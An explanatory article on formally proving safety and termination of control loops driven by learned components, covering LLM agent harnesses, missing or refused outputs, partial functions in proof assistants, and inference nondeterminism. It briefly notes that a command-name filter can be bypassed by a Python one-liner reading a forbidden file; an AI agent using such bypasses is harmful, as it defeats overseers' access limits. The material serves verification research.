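# Proving that a control loop works when a learned component chooses its actions

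## The control loop, its learned component and what a proof is about

A control loop is a cycle in which a program reads the state of some system, chooses an action, applies it and reads the new state. A thermostat, a car's cruise control and a coding agent that runs commands and reads their output all run control loops. Engineers call the system the *plant*, whether it is a vehicle or a directory of source code. Traditionally a person wrote the rule that picks the action. In many current loops, the rule is instead a trained neural network or language model, which is the loop's *learned component*.

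Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, a proof covers every run that a mathematical model of the system allows, so the work begins with writing that model.

### The loop as a transition system

The usual model is a discrete transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a set of initial states and a transition relation. A triple $(s, a, s')$ belongs to the relation if action $a$, taken in state $s$, can lead to state $s'$. The full definition also labels each state with the basic facts that hold in it, such as "the conference room is busy". A behaviour is a finite or infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows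 the transition relation.

The relation that describes the plant is not a function, because one action can have several outcomes. For example, the road may be wet or dry, and a test suite may pass or hang. The set $F(s, a)$ contains every state that can follow when the loop takes action $a$ in state $s$. In each cycle, the loop reads the state $s_k$, gets an action $a_k$ from the component, and ends in a state $s_{k+1}$ in $F(s_k, a_k)$.

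If a person wrote the rule $\pi$ that picks the action, we can substitute $\pi(s_k)$ for $a_k$ and remove the action from the model. This leaves a set of states, some initial states and a next-state relation, which is how *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes algorithms in general. The substitution is also valid for a learned component, but a person or a proof tool can rarely work with the result.

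One way around this is to treat the component as a black box. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) does this for an automated car, using a logic for systems whose state also changes continuously between decisions. In each pass through the loop, the environment places an obstacle and a nominal controller requests an acceleration. A small safety controller tests the request and overrides it if the test fails. The car then moves for some time up to a limit $T$, and the loop repeats any number of times. The nominal controller can be any algorithm, and the model specifies only the range in which its requests lie.

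### Two kinds of learned component

A *neural network policy* maps a reading of the state to an action, for example a camera image and a speed to a steering angle. The weights determine its output for any input, and anyone can compute that output by running the network. But a proof needs statements such as "the output is full braking whenever the gap is under 10 m", which the weights do not provide. Manganaris and colleagues list related complaints about such policies: people cannot interpret them, they generalise poorly to situations unlike the training data, and small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt them.

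A network that computes with finite precision has finitely many internal states, so one could in principle convert its weights into an explicit finite-state machine. According to *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), however, the resulting machines are prohibitively large. The paper's remedy is to extract a smaller discrete controller, verify it, and then identify the conditions under which its correctness carries over to the network. Testing is not a general solution either. For controllers that work on an unbounded grid, the paper proves that no algorithm can take any two of them and compute a length $L$ such that agreement on all inputs up to length $L$ guarantees agreement on every input.

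The other kind is a language model, which produces only text. To act, it needs a *harness*, an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop, executes the actions it proposes and decides when to stop. Microsoft (2026) describes a harness as the scaffolding that turns a language model into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains OpenAI's version step by step. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message instead.

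The state of this loop includes the files on the machine and the whole conversation so far. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block whose content the harness cannot read. The harness itself, however, is conventional code, and one can prove things about it by conventional means.

The harness often leaves the decision to stop to the model. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) object that in the dominant frameworks a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. They cite a count by Wei in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used some variant of the unstructured agent loop rather than an explicit graph of steps. Most frameworks offer iteration caps or recursion limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) stresses the importance of whether such a limit covers the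 path by which results return to the model, since without such a limit on that path the loop can call the model and its tools forever.

### Safety, liveness and how to prove them

A specification for a program that ends usually has a *precondition*, which must hold when the program starts, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when it stops. Lamport credits Robert Floyd's 1967 paper with methods for proving that a program can stop only in a state that meets the postcondition, and that it does stop. But Lamport worked on programs made of several concurrent processes. Few of these programs end, so he needed something more general. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) therefore separates *safety* properties, which state that something will not happen, from *liveness* properties, which state that something must happen.

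"The car never touches the obstacle" and "the agent never writes outside its working directory" are safety properties. "The car eventually comes to rest" and "the agent eventually returns a result" are liveness properties.

The exact definitions came later, from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property $P$ as a set of executions. Then:

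- $P$ is a safety property if every execution outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into $P$. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards repairs it.
- $P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in $P$. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing may still come.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, total correctness combines partial correctness (a safety property) with termination (a liveness property).

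Many liveness requirements become safety requirements when an engineer adds a deadline. "The component eventually returns an action" is a liveness property because no finite wait can refute it. If the requirement is instead "the component returns an action within half a second", it is a safety property, because half a second without an action violates it and nothing later can undo the violation.

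The two classes also call for different proofs. A safety proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Selvaraj and colleagues list three things to show: the initial conditions imply the invariant, one pass through the loop preserves it, and the invariant implies the requirement. The second is the most demanding because, as Lamport points out, it must hold from every state that satisfies the invariant, even states that no run of the program can reach. In return, the proof only has to examine a single cycle.

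To prove termination or another liveness property, one looks for a *variant*, a quantity that falls in every cycle and cannot fall for ever. The simplest example is a counter of remaining attempts. If it is a whole number, drops by one each cycle and cannot go below zero, the loop ends. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this argument for a single agent loop.

Whether a loop should end depends on its job. An agent fixing a bug should finish, and a run that goes on indefinitely has failed even if each step was harmless. A cruise controller should keep running for as long as the driver leaves it on, so a proof that it terminates while still switched on would show a defect. Each *cycle* of the controller must still end in time, or the car continues without a new decision.

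### A car and an obstacle

In one example, a car is travelling at $v = 10$ m/s towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at up to $b = 5$ m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its control loop runs once every $T = 0.5$ s. At the start of each cycle, a learned component proposes an acceleration $a$ between −5 and 2 m/s², and the car holds the chosen value until the next cycle. The gap to the obstacle must never fall below zero.

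The invariant has to exclude states from which a crash is already unavoidable. The requirement itself, "the gap is at least zero", doesn't exclude them, so it fails as an invariant at the middle step. A car doing 10 m/s with 1 m of road left satisfies the requirement, but even under full braking it travels 4.375 m in the next half-second.

Under full braking the speed after $t$ seconds is $v - bt$, so the car stops after $v/b = 2$ s. In that time it covers

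$$v \cdot \frac{v}{b} - \frac{1}{2}\, b \left(\frac{v}{b}\right)^2 = \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which is 10 m at the present speed. This suggests the invariant "the gap is at least $v^2/(2b)$". It implies the requirement, since $v^2/(2b)$ is never negative, and it holds at the start if the car begins at least 10 m away. Full braking preserves it from any state. While the car brakes, the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance that the car covers, so whatever margin it had, it keeps. After one cycle of braking from a gap of exactly 10 m, for example, the speed is 7.5 m/s, the gap is 5.625 m, and the stopping distance is also 5.625 m.

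Any other action spends some of the margin. A cycle with acceleration $a$ preserves the invariant if the gap at its start covers the distance travelled during the cycle plus the stopping distance from the speed at its end. As long as the car does not come to rest within the cycle, the condition is

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; vT + \frac{1}{2}\,aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

For full acceleration the terms are 5 m, 0.25 m and 12.1 m, which makes 17.35 m. Four choices at 10 m/s compare as follows:

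| Acceleration held for the cycle | Distance in the cycle | Speed at the end | Stopping distance from there | Gap needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 m/s² (full braking) | 4.375 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.625 m | 10 m |
| −2.5 m/s² | 4.69 m | 8.75 m/s | 7.66 m | 12.34 m |
| 0 | 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m |
| 2 m/s² (full acceleration) | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |

If the component chooses full acceleration when the gap is even slightly below the threshold, the car can't avoid a collision. From a gap of 17 m, for example, it ends the cycle at 11 m/s with 11.75 m left. It needs 12.1 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at just under 2 m/s even with maximum braking from then on.

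Selvaraj and colleagues use the same three-term sum in their corrected safety controller's test. The safety distance in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) also reduces to this sum when the vehicle ahead is stationary and the response time is one cycle. Their formula comes from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules simple enough for proofs. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues too can treat the main controller as a black box, because a simpler one takes over when the distance gets too short.

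We have not yet shown that the car ever stops. If it brakes fully in every cycle, its speed falls by 2.5 m/s each time and reaches zero after four cycles, so the number of braking cycles still needed serves as a variant. Speed alone would not serve as one, because a component could halve the speed in every cycle once the car is down to 5 m/s. Given a few metres of road, the car would stay safe and keep slowing, but it would never come to rest.

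The safety argument assumed that the component outputs an acceleration in every cycle, that this acceleration lies between −5 and 2, and that the component brakes whenever the gap is too short for anything else. The stopping argument assumed that the component chooses to brake. A learned component may violate any of these assumptions, and recent designs for language-model agents already allow for that. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a call to an agent has an optional value as its type, because the agent may fail to produce a result. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves an invariant for every possible sequence of model outputs. If the car's component returns nothing, $F(s, a)$ has no $a$, while the obstacle still gets 5 m closer every half-second. If the output is arbitrary, it may be full acceleration at 10 m from the obstacle. Which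 parts of the proof still hold if the component may return no output or an arbitrary one?

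## What it means for the component to return nothing

A learned component may return nothing because the network is still computing, the reply is in the wrong format, or the loop cannot allow the requested action. A definition that covers all three cases needs a deadline $D$ and, for each state $s$, the set $P(s)$ of actions that the specification permits. The component returns a *usable* action in state $s$ if its computation ends within $D$, the result decodes to an action $a$ in $A$, and $a$ lies in $P(s)$. Otherwise, the cycle has a *missing output*, and the component is *undefined* at $s$ in that cycle.

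When the car is moving at 10 m/s with a gap of 17 m, $P(s)$ contains the accelerations from −5 to about 1.71 m/s². With a gap of 8 m, $P(s)$ is empty, because the car needs 10 m to stop even under full braking.

| What goes wrong | Example | What reveals it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computation never ends | A command waits for keyboard input that never comes | Nothing: a timer shows only that no answer has come yet | Never |
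| The computation ends too late | Other programs occupy the processor | A timer | At the deadline |
| The program crashes | It runs out of memory | The operating system, or a timer if the whole machine fails | Usually at once |
| The output is not a number | The network divides zero by zero | A test on the value | On return |
| The output does not parse | A tool call lacks a closing bracket | The parser | On return |
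| The model refuses | It replies that it cannot help | A refusal flag if the interface has one, otherwise a judgement about meaning | On return, or not at all |
| The action is outside $P(s)$ | 2 m/s² at a gap of 17 m | A membership test | On return, before the loop applies the action |
| $P(s)$ is empty | 10 m/s at a gap of 8 m | A test on the state alone | Before the query |

At the deadline, the loop cannot tell a computation that will never end from one that needs another millisecond, so it has to stop waiting for either.

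Not-a-number values are easy to detect, but some range checks miss them. Under the usual floating-point standard, every ordering comparison with such a value is false. A check that overrides the component if $a > 1.71$ therefore lets the value through, while a check that accepts only $-5 \le a \le 1.71$ rejects it.

Refusals are harder because a refusal can be a well-formed output. *Language-Based Agent Control* provides some indirect evidence of this. Its harness prompts the model for a Haskell program and rejects any program that fails to type-check. On a set of workplace-messaging tasks, only 7 of 2,688 runs used up their retries this way. Yet 263 of the 1,344 runs without security policies failed, going by the paper's results table, and the paper attributes most of those failures to refusals. So more than a hundred refusals must have reached the harness either as well-typed programs that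 did not do the task or as errors from outside the type-checker.

Testing whether an action lies in $P(s)$ is simple arithmetic for the car, but it can be very hard for an agent that runs shell commands, because the text of a command may give little indication of what it does. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives the example of a rule that matches command names and fails to catch a one-line Python program that reads a forbidden file.

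If $P(s)$ is empty, no component can help. We can avoid this by proving in advance that the loop never reaches such a state, using an invariant like the car's. If the model had no next step from such a state, a safety proof would miss the problem because the run would end there, leaving no later states to check.

### Whether the component will return

A feedforward neural network, in which data pass through a fixed sequence of layers without looping back, always finishes in principle. Each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple function to every entry. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output needs 100 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 1,101,000 multiplications, whatever the camera shows. At a billion multiplications per second, that takes about a millisecond, which is within the car's limit of half a second.

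A deadline limits elapsed time, and the network's operation count bounds that time only if we can also bound the time per operation, the time spent waiting for memory and the time lost to interruptions by other programs. A proof that the network meets its deadline is therefore largely a proof about the hardware and the scheduler.

A language model makes a similar pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and stops when it produces an end marker. It may never produce one, so a harness or provider has to cap the number of tokens. With a cap, each reply again takes a bounded number of operations. The tool calls between replies may still have no bound, because a tool can be any program, including one the model has just written.

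No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program returns. Suppose a program $H$ could correctly determine, for any program $p$ and any input $x$, whether $p$ returns on $x$. We could then write a program $Q$ that takes a program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ returns when given its own text as input. If $H$ outputs yes, $Q$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs no, $Q$ returns. When $Q$ runs on its own text, it therefore returns exactly if $H$ outputs that it does not, so $H$'s output is wrong.

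Shahin (2021), in *Towards Assurance-Driven Architectural Decomposition of Software Systems*, adds that almost all questions about performance reduce to this one, so there is no general way to check in advance that programs meet their time limits. Shahin proposes writing computations using only constructs that always terminate. The compiler can then infer a bound on every loop, or require one from the programmer, and calculate the worst-case running time. A feedforward network already uses only constructs that terminate.

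The impossibility result does not rule out proofs about particular programs, or analysis tools that may answer "unknown". It also does not apply when the number of steps is bounded. One can decide whether a program returns on a given input within a million steps by running it for a million steps. A timer in the control loop does much the same thing by checking whether the component returns before a deadline.

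### Four ways to represent a missing output

Suppose for the moment that, in a given state, the component either always answers or never does. We can then describe it as a *partial function* $\pi : S \rightharpoonup A$, a function that has no value for some inputs. Its domain, $\mathrm{dom}(\pi)$, is the set of states in which the component returns a usable action. *Why the Constant Undefined* notes that mathematicians usually treat such a function as a total function on its domain.

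Standard logic assumes that every expression denotes something, so a logic with partial functions needs extra rules. *Conservativity of Type Theory over Higher-order Arithmetic* (2023) uses a logic in which $\pi(s){\downarrow}$ means "$\pi(s)$ is defined", and in which any basic claim about a term implies that the term is defined. A proof of $\pi(s) \le 2$ therefore also proves that the component returns an action in state $s$. The logic also has a weaker equality, $\pi(s) \simeq \rho(s)$, which holds if both sides are undefined or if both are defined and equal. This equality is useful for comparing a network with a simpler controller extracted from it, because the two should return nothing in the same states and return the same action in every other state.

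The specification languages B and Z also have partial functions. According to *{log}* (2025), they require a proof, each time a specification applies a partial function, that the argument lies in the domain. *Undefined Expressions and Logic in Z and B* considers systems with partial functions, only two truth values and the axiom that $x = x$ for every term. Such systems cannot include a rule that infers from $y = f(x)$ that $f$ actually maps $x$ to $y$. With that rule, the trivial statement $\pi(s) = \pi(s)$ would prove that the component returns an action in every state.

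Another representation adds an element $\bot$, read "bottom", to the set of actions. This gives a total function

$$\pi_\bot : S \to A \cup \{\bot\},$$

whose value is $\bot$ wherever $\pi$ is undefined. The price, as *Foundations* (2020) points out, is that arithmetic has to handle the new element too. For example, the car's speed after a cycle, $v + aT$, needs a value when $a = \bot$, and the natural choice is $\bot$ again.

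In domain theory, a mathematical theory of computable partial functions, $\bot$ stands for a computation that never returns. No program can test for it, because the test would never return either. Müller and Slind's *Treating Partiality in a Logic of Total Functions* illustrates this with a shoe shop where a clerk goes to look for the customer's size. If the clerk does not come back, the customer cannot tell whether the search is endless or the shoes are out of stock.

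An *option type* also adds one element to the set of actions, but here it is an ordinary value that a program can test. A function of type $S \to \mathrm{Option}\,A$ returns either $\mathrm{Some}(a)$, which contains the action $a$, or $\mathrm{None}$. The loop has to unpack the result before it can apply an action, and a compiler that checks for missing branches will reject a harness with no branch for $\mathrm{None}$, so the programmer must decide what the car does in that case.

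Finally, one can avoid undefined terms by *under-specification*, which *Avoiding the Undefined by Underspecification* (Gries and Schneider, 1995) sets out. Here $\pi : S \to A$ is an ordinary total function, and the specification does not constrain its value outside the intended domain. *A Completeness Proof for A Regular Predicate Logic with Undefined Truth Value* (2021) quotes the standard illustration, in which $x/0$ could be 2.4 or any other real number.

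Many proofs rely on this representation because several widely used proof assistants (programs that check formal proofs) treat functions this way. In Isabelle/HOL, for example, if `f` is a function from type `a` to type `b` and `x` has type `a`, then `f x` is always a value of type `b`, as Breitner explains. To define a function on only part of its type, the Isabelle tutorial uses `if x ∈ dom f then t else arbitrary`, where `arbitrary` is a constant about which nothing is known.

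### How a total function hides a missing answer

In Isabelle, the following line is a complete proof that the component answers:

`lemma "∃a. policy s = a" by simp`

The lemma states that some action `a` equals `policy s`. The prover accepts it for every state, even if the definition of `policy` doesn't cover `s`, because the type of `policy` guarantees that `policy s` is some action. To prove that the car's loop never gets stuck, we need a next state in $F(s, \pi(s))$ for every $s$. If the model gives every action at least one outcome, the proof succeeds immediately, and no step in it corresponds to waiting for the network.

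The action's type may let the prover conclude even more about the missing action. If we define actions as accelerations between −5 and 2 m/s², the prover will also accept that the missing acceleration lies in that range, but not that it is −5 when the gap is 10 m. So the safety proof fails, as it should, at the step that needs a particular action, while the proof that the loop keeps running succeeds without a warning.

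A running program may behave differently from its logical counterpart. *Hipster* (2014) gives the example of the function that returns the first element of a list. Applied to an empty list, it gives an unknown value in Isabelle but crashes in the programming language Haskell. Hipster, a tool that tests conjectures about Isabelle functions by running them as Haskell programs, therefore substitutes a random value for the crash. Because of this substitution, the tests match the logic but cannot show what the crash would do.

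The argument for under-specification is that it keeps proofs simple. There are only two truth values, every term denotes something, and the usual rules of equality apply without side conditions. *A Completeness Proof for A Regular Predicate Logic with Undefined Truth Value* rejects the approach for reasoning about equations and inequalities in everyday mathematics, but grants that it works well for proving programs correct. Müller and Slind add a practical reason to stay with total functions. When they wrote, few of the special logics for partial functions had working tools, and none was clearly better than the others, whereas provers based on total functions were starting to be used in industry.

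They also give the best argument for option types. Their example is a unification algorithm, which looks for substitutions that make two expressions equal and may find none. Because it returns either a substitution or an explicit failure, other code can call it without knowing in advance which inputs will succeed. With an under-specified function, callers need to know this, and it becomes harder to keep track of as calls move further from the definition. However, option types require a good deal of code that only unpacks results and passes failures along, and the Isabelle tutorial calls the unpacking the method's main drawback.

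*Abstraction Logic* (2022) compares unspecified values with a designated error value and also concludes that the error value is better for reasoning about whether a term is undefined, because one can prove that the term equals the error value or that it does not. Proofs about a control loop with a learned component need this kind of reasoning, so an option type seems the better choice where the component's output enters the loop. Under-specification remains reasonable later in a proof, after a separate step has shown that the state lies in the domain. A partial function or $\bot$ more accurately describes a computation that may run forever.

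An option type does not by itself keep the loop from waiting on a network that hangs. In Isabelle, a policy that returns an optional action is still a total function, so the one-line lemma holds for it too, with "some result" in place of "some action". If the network hangs, $\mathrm{None}$ has to come from a timer outside the network. The type accurately describes the component and its timer together, assuming the timer works.

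### What recent calculi assume about the model

Several recent papers define small formal languages, or *calculi*, for programs that call language models, and prove theorems about every program in the language. Each paper must specify what a model call can do.

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest assumption, that every model call returns and every tool is a total function. In this calculus, a model call is a function from strings to strings, a tool is an external function, and a guard tests a result against a decidable condition. The main theorem states that a well-typed program either produces a value of the right type or fails at a guard. The proof treats each construct in turn and uses the assumption for model and tool calls, so a program can get stuck only at a failed guard. The termination theorem likewise assumes that each model or tool call ends.

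A proof assistant has checked these theorems, but the checked version takes both assumptions as axioms. Liu concedes that they may not hold for real services, which have timeouts and rate limits. The safety theorem therefore does not cover a model call that hangs, a tool that crashes or a service that rejects a request. It covers a refusal only as a string, which counts as a successful result unless a guard catches it. The theorem also assumes that whatever sorts a reply into cases always picks one of the listed cases, but Liu's overview describes a configuration that has no default branch and fails at run time on any other input.

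λ_A is also inconsistent about what happens when a loop has no steps left. In the overview, a loop with a limit of zero reduces to $\bot$ and is stuck. In the formal rules, it returns its input unchanged. The difference matters for missing outputs, because under the formal rule an agent that runs out of steps hands back its last intermediate value in the same form as a finished answer. Anything downstream would need a guard to tell the two apart.

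*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) makes more failures visible. Its calculus parses each reply and returns either `[true, value]` or `[false, error]`, much like an option type with a message attached. A program can test the flag and query the model again. In one printed run, GPT-5.2 needed three attempts to write a factorial function that parsed. The main theorem limits how secret or untrusted data can influence results, and it holds for arbitrary replies because it needs no assumptions about the parser's output.

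In this calculus, the probabilities of all final outcomes may add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the program runs forever or that a failed security check blocks it, since neither kind of run has a final outcome. The main theorem allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes. A further theorem shows that the interpreter behaves as the calculus prescribes. It assumes that the probabilities of the model's possible replies to any prompt add up to exactly 1, which means that the model always replies.

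*Language-Based Agent Control* models the language model as an *oracle*, an arbitrary computable function that takes a prompt, a set of available definitions and a limit on nested agent calls, and outputs a program. If the program type-checks, the agent call returns it inside $\mathrm{Some}$. Otherwise, the call returns the paper's equivalent of $\mathrm{None}$. The soundness theorem is that any property the host language's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs with agent calls. These properties concern the sequences of tool calls a program can make, such as whether it writes only to authorised directories. The oracle is arbitrary, so the theorem holds even if the model writes bad or hostile programs.

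It does not show that an agent call returns, because both rules assume that the oracle has produced a program. It also does not show that the result will be a $\mathrm{Some}$. The paper describes its example policies as covering computations that "eventually produce a value", but its conclusion lists termination among the guarantees that richer types could add later. After repeated type errors, the software raises a run-time error, whereas the calculus would return a value that the surrounding program can test.

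The theorem also leaves out nondeterminism. The oracle is a function, so the same prompt, definitions and limit always yield the same program, whereas a real model may answer differently the second time. Garby and colleagues avoid this restriction in their interpreter by also giving the oracle the number of the call, so two identical conversations can receive different replies. *Language-Based Agent Control* holds that nondeterminism is irrelevant to the properties it considers. For properties that do require a deterministic model, the paper suggests a wrapper that stores and reuses the reply to each prompt.

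## What it means for the component to be nondeterministic

A component is nondeterministic if the same input can lead to different outputs. *Language-Based Agent Control* and Liu both rule this out, Liu by considering only models at temperature 0, where the model should always produce its top-scoring output. Whether a real component is this predictable depends on why its outputs vary. They may vary because the model of the loop leaves the choice of action open, because a sampler draws the output at random, or because the software's results change with conditions its user cannot see.

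### Where the variation comes from

Let $C(s)$ be the set of actions that the component may output in state $s$, according to the model of the loop. It can be larger than $P(s)$, the set that the specification permits. For the car, $C(s)$ contains every acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s², however close the obstacle is. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer start from a car that either accelerates at a fixed rate or coasts, with no rule for choosing between the two. The model covers every controller that stays within $C(s)$, so nothing in the car has to be random. Fulton and Platzer use this freedom for learning. A proof shows that several actions are safe, and a learning algorithm finds which of them works best.

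Random sampling is a feature of the component itself. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the sampler draws token $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. If only two tokens matter and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.2$. Temperature 0 stands for the limit, in which the sampler always takes the top-scoring token. This is *greedy decoding*. Users of hosted models may not control the temperature at all. *AgentFairBench* (2026) got a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls to its main hosted model, and estimates from this that the model was running at a temperature of roughly 0.85.

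Even greedy decoding can vary, because computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and its *kernels* (the programs that run on the graphics processor) may split long sums differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. The kernel computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$ on two cores if the row is alone in the batch, but adds the whole row from left to right on one core if the batch has four rows.

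Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two runs diverge. In one run, "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" leads by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different word in each run, and every later token depends on that word.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, disputes this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gives results identical to the last bit, and a model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. The article instead attributes the variation to batch size, which depends on how busy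 the server is. In this account, the server is a deterministic function of all the requests it is processing, but each user knows only their own. Whether a component counts as deterministic therefore depends partly on what the state includes. A control loop's state cannot include other users' requests, so the loop's model has to treat their effect as a nondeterministic choice.

### How much outputs vary at temperature 0

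Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 completions from Qwen3-235B-A22B at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

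Yuan and colleagues ran four smaller models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 with 32-bit numbers, so higher precision greatly reduced the variation but did not always remove it.

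In an agent loop, one different word can lead to a different command. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B in one harness solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in each run. Some of this variation may come from the tools and their timing rather than from the model.

Greedy decoding is sometimes exactly reproducible. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found this on their local setup in *Same Patient, Different Order*, so they tested their clinical agents at temperatures 0.05 and 0.7. They replayed each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. On 43 tasks, the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B placed a medical order in at least one run at temperature 0.7, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of these tasks, some runs placed no order. Yet the benchmark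 failed every run on 22 of the 43 tasks, so a consistent score is weak evidence that an agent acts consistently.

### What seeds and fixed kernels restore

A sampler's random draws come from a generator that repeats the same sequence when it starts from the same *seed*. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this from numerical reproducibility, which depends on the kernels and the server. A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same text if the probabilities shift. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where they can change the sampled text. The seed must also be tied to the request, as Zhao and colleagues do, because a request that moves to a different slot in the batch would otherwise receive different random numbers.

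*Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 of its completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, they increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown, with throughput falling by 56% when a single request that needs determinism forces the whole batch onto the slower kernels. CoRun avoids most of this slowdown because it can keep most of the fast kernels. It processes each prompt on its own, then pads the batch to a constant size while the model generates tokens.

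The existing deterministic modes do not remove all variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference servers, by comparing raw token scores bit by bit. vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons for Llama3.1-8B, but every deterministic configuration of both servers produced mismatches in every category of test for Gemma3-4B. vLLM's mode matched in none of the 90 comparisons in which the server processed a prompt in chunks rather than whole.

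Qin and colleagues then built a server and proved it deterministic. If two requests have the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, they get identical scores and tokens at every position both reach. The theorem holds for one fixed combination of hardware, compiler and number format, and it relies on unverified parts such as the compiler. It does not show that a request ever finishes, and a server that always returned zeros would satisfy it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that changing the number of processors that share the model can also alter greedy outputs, and they wrote kernels that prevent this.

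Determinism lets engineers replay a failure, but it is of limited help in proofs about a control loop. The component becomes a function whose output in a given state nobody knows until they run it. Liu's termination theorem, for example, relies on a step limit and would hold even if the replies varied.

### Demonic, angelic and probabilistic readings

A proof has to fix what it means for a claim to hold when several runs are possible.

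- Under *demonic* choice, the claim must hold in every run, as if a demon picked the worst option each time.
- Under *angelic* choice, it must hold in at least one run.
- Under *probabilistic* choice, each state comes with a probability distribution over $C(s)$, and the runs in which the claim holds must have a total probability of at least some stated $p$.

Fulton and Platzer's logic has a symbol for each of the first two. For a program $\alpha$ and a condition $\varphi$, the formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in every state that $\alpha$ can reach, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in at least one of those states.

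Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 17 m from the obstacle, and in each cycle the component outputs either full braking or full acceleration. The claim is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

| Reading | What it assumes about the component | Does the claim hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonic | Only that it outputs one of the two actions | No | It may accelerate in the first cycle, after which a collision is unavoidable |
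| Angelic | That the right action gets picked whenever there is one | Yes | Four cycles of braking stop the car with 7 m to spare |
| Probabilistic | That it brakes with probability 0.99 in each cycle, whatever happened before | With a probability between 0.961 and 0.99 | Four braking cycles in a row have probability $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$, and the fatal first choice has probability 0.01 |

If a safety controller substitutes full braking whenever acceleration would break the invariant, the claim also holds demonically. The invariant rules out a collision, and a calculation shows that the car stops. The car's margin, the gap minus the stopping distance, starts at 7 m. Braking leaves the margin unchanged, while accelerating from speed $v$ reduces it by $0.7v + 0.35$ metres. Each acceleration therefore uses at least 0.35 m, so the component can accelerate in at most 20 cycles before the car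 stops. The car brakes in every other cycle, losing 2.5 m/s each time.

The component and the plant need not have the same reading. A designer looking for a controller may treat the action as angelic and the road as demonic:

$$\exists a \in C(s) \;\; \forall s' \in F(s,a): \; s' \text{ satisfies the invariant.}$$

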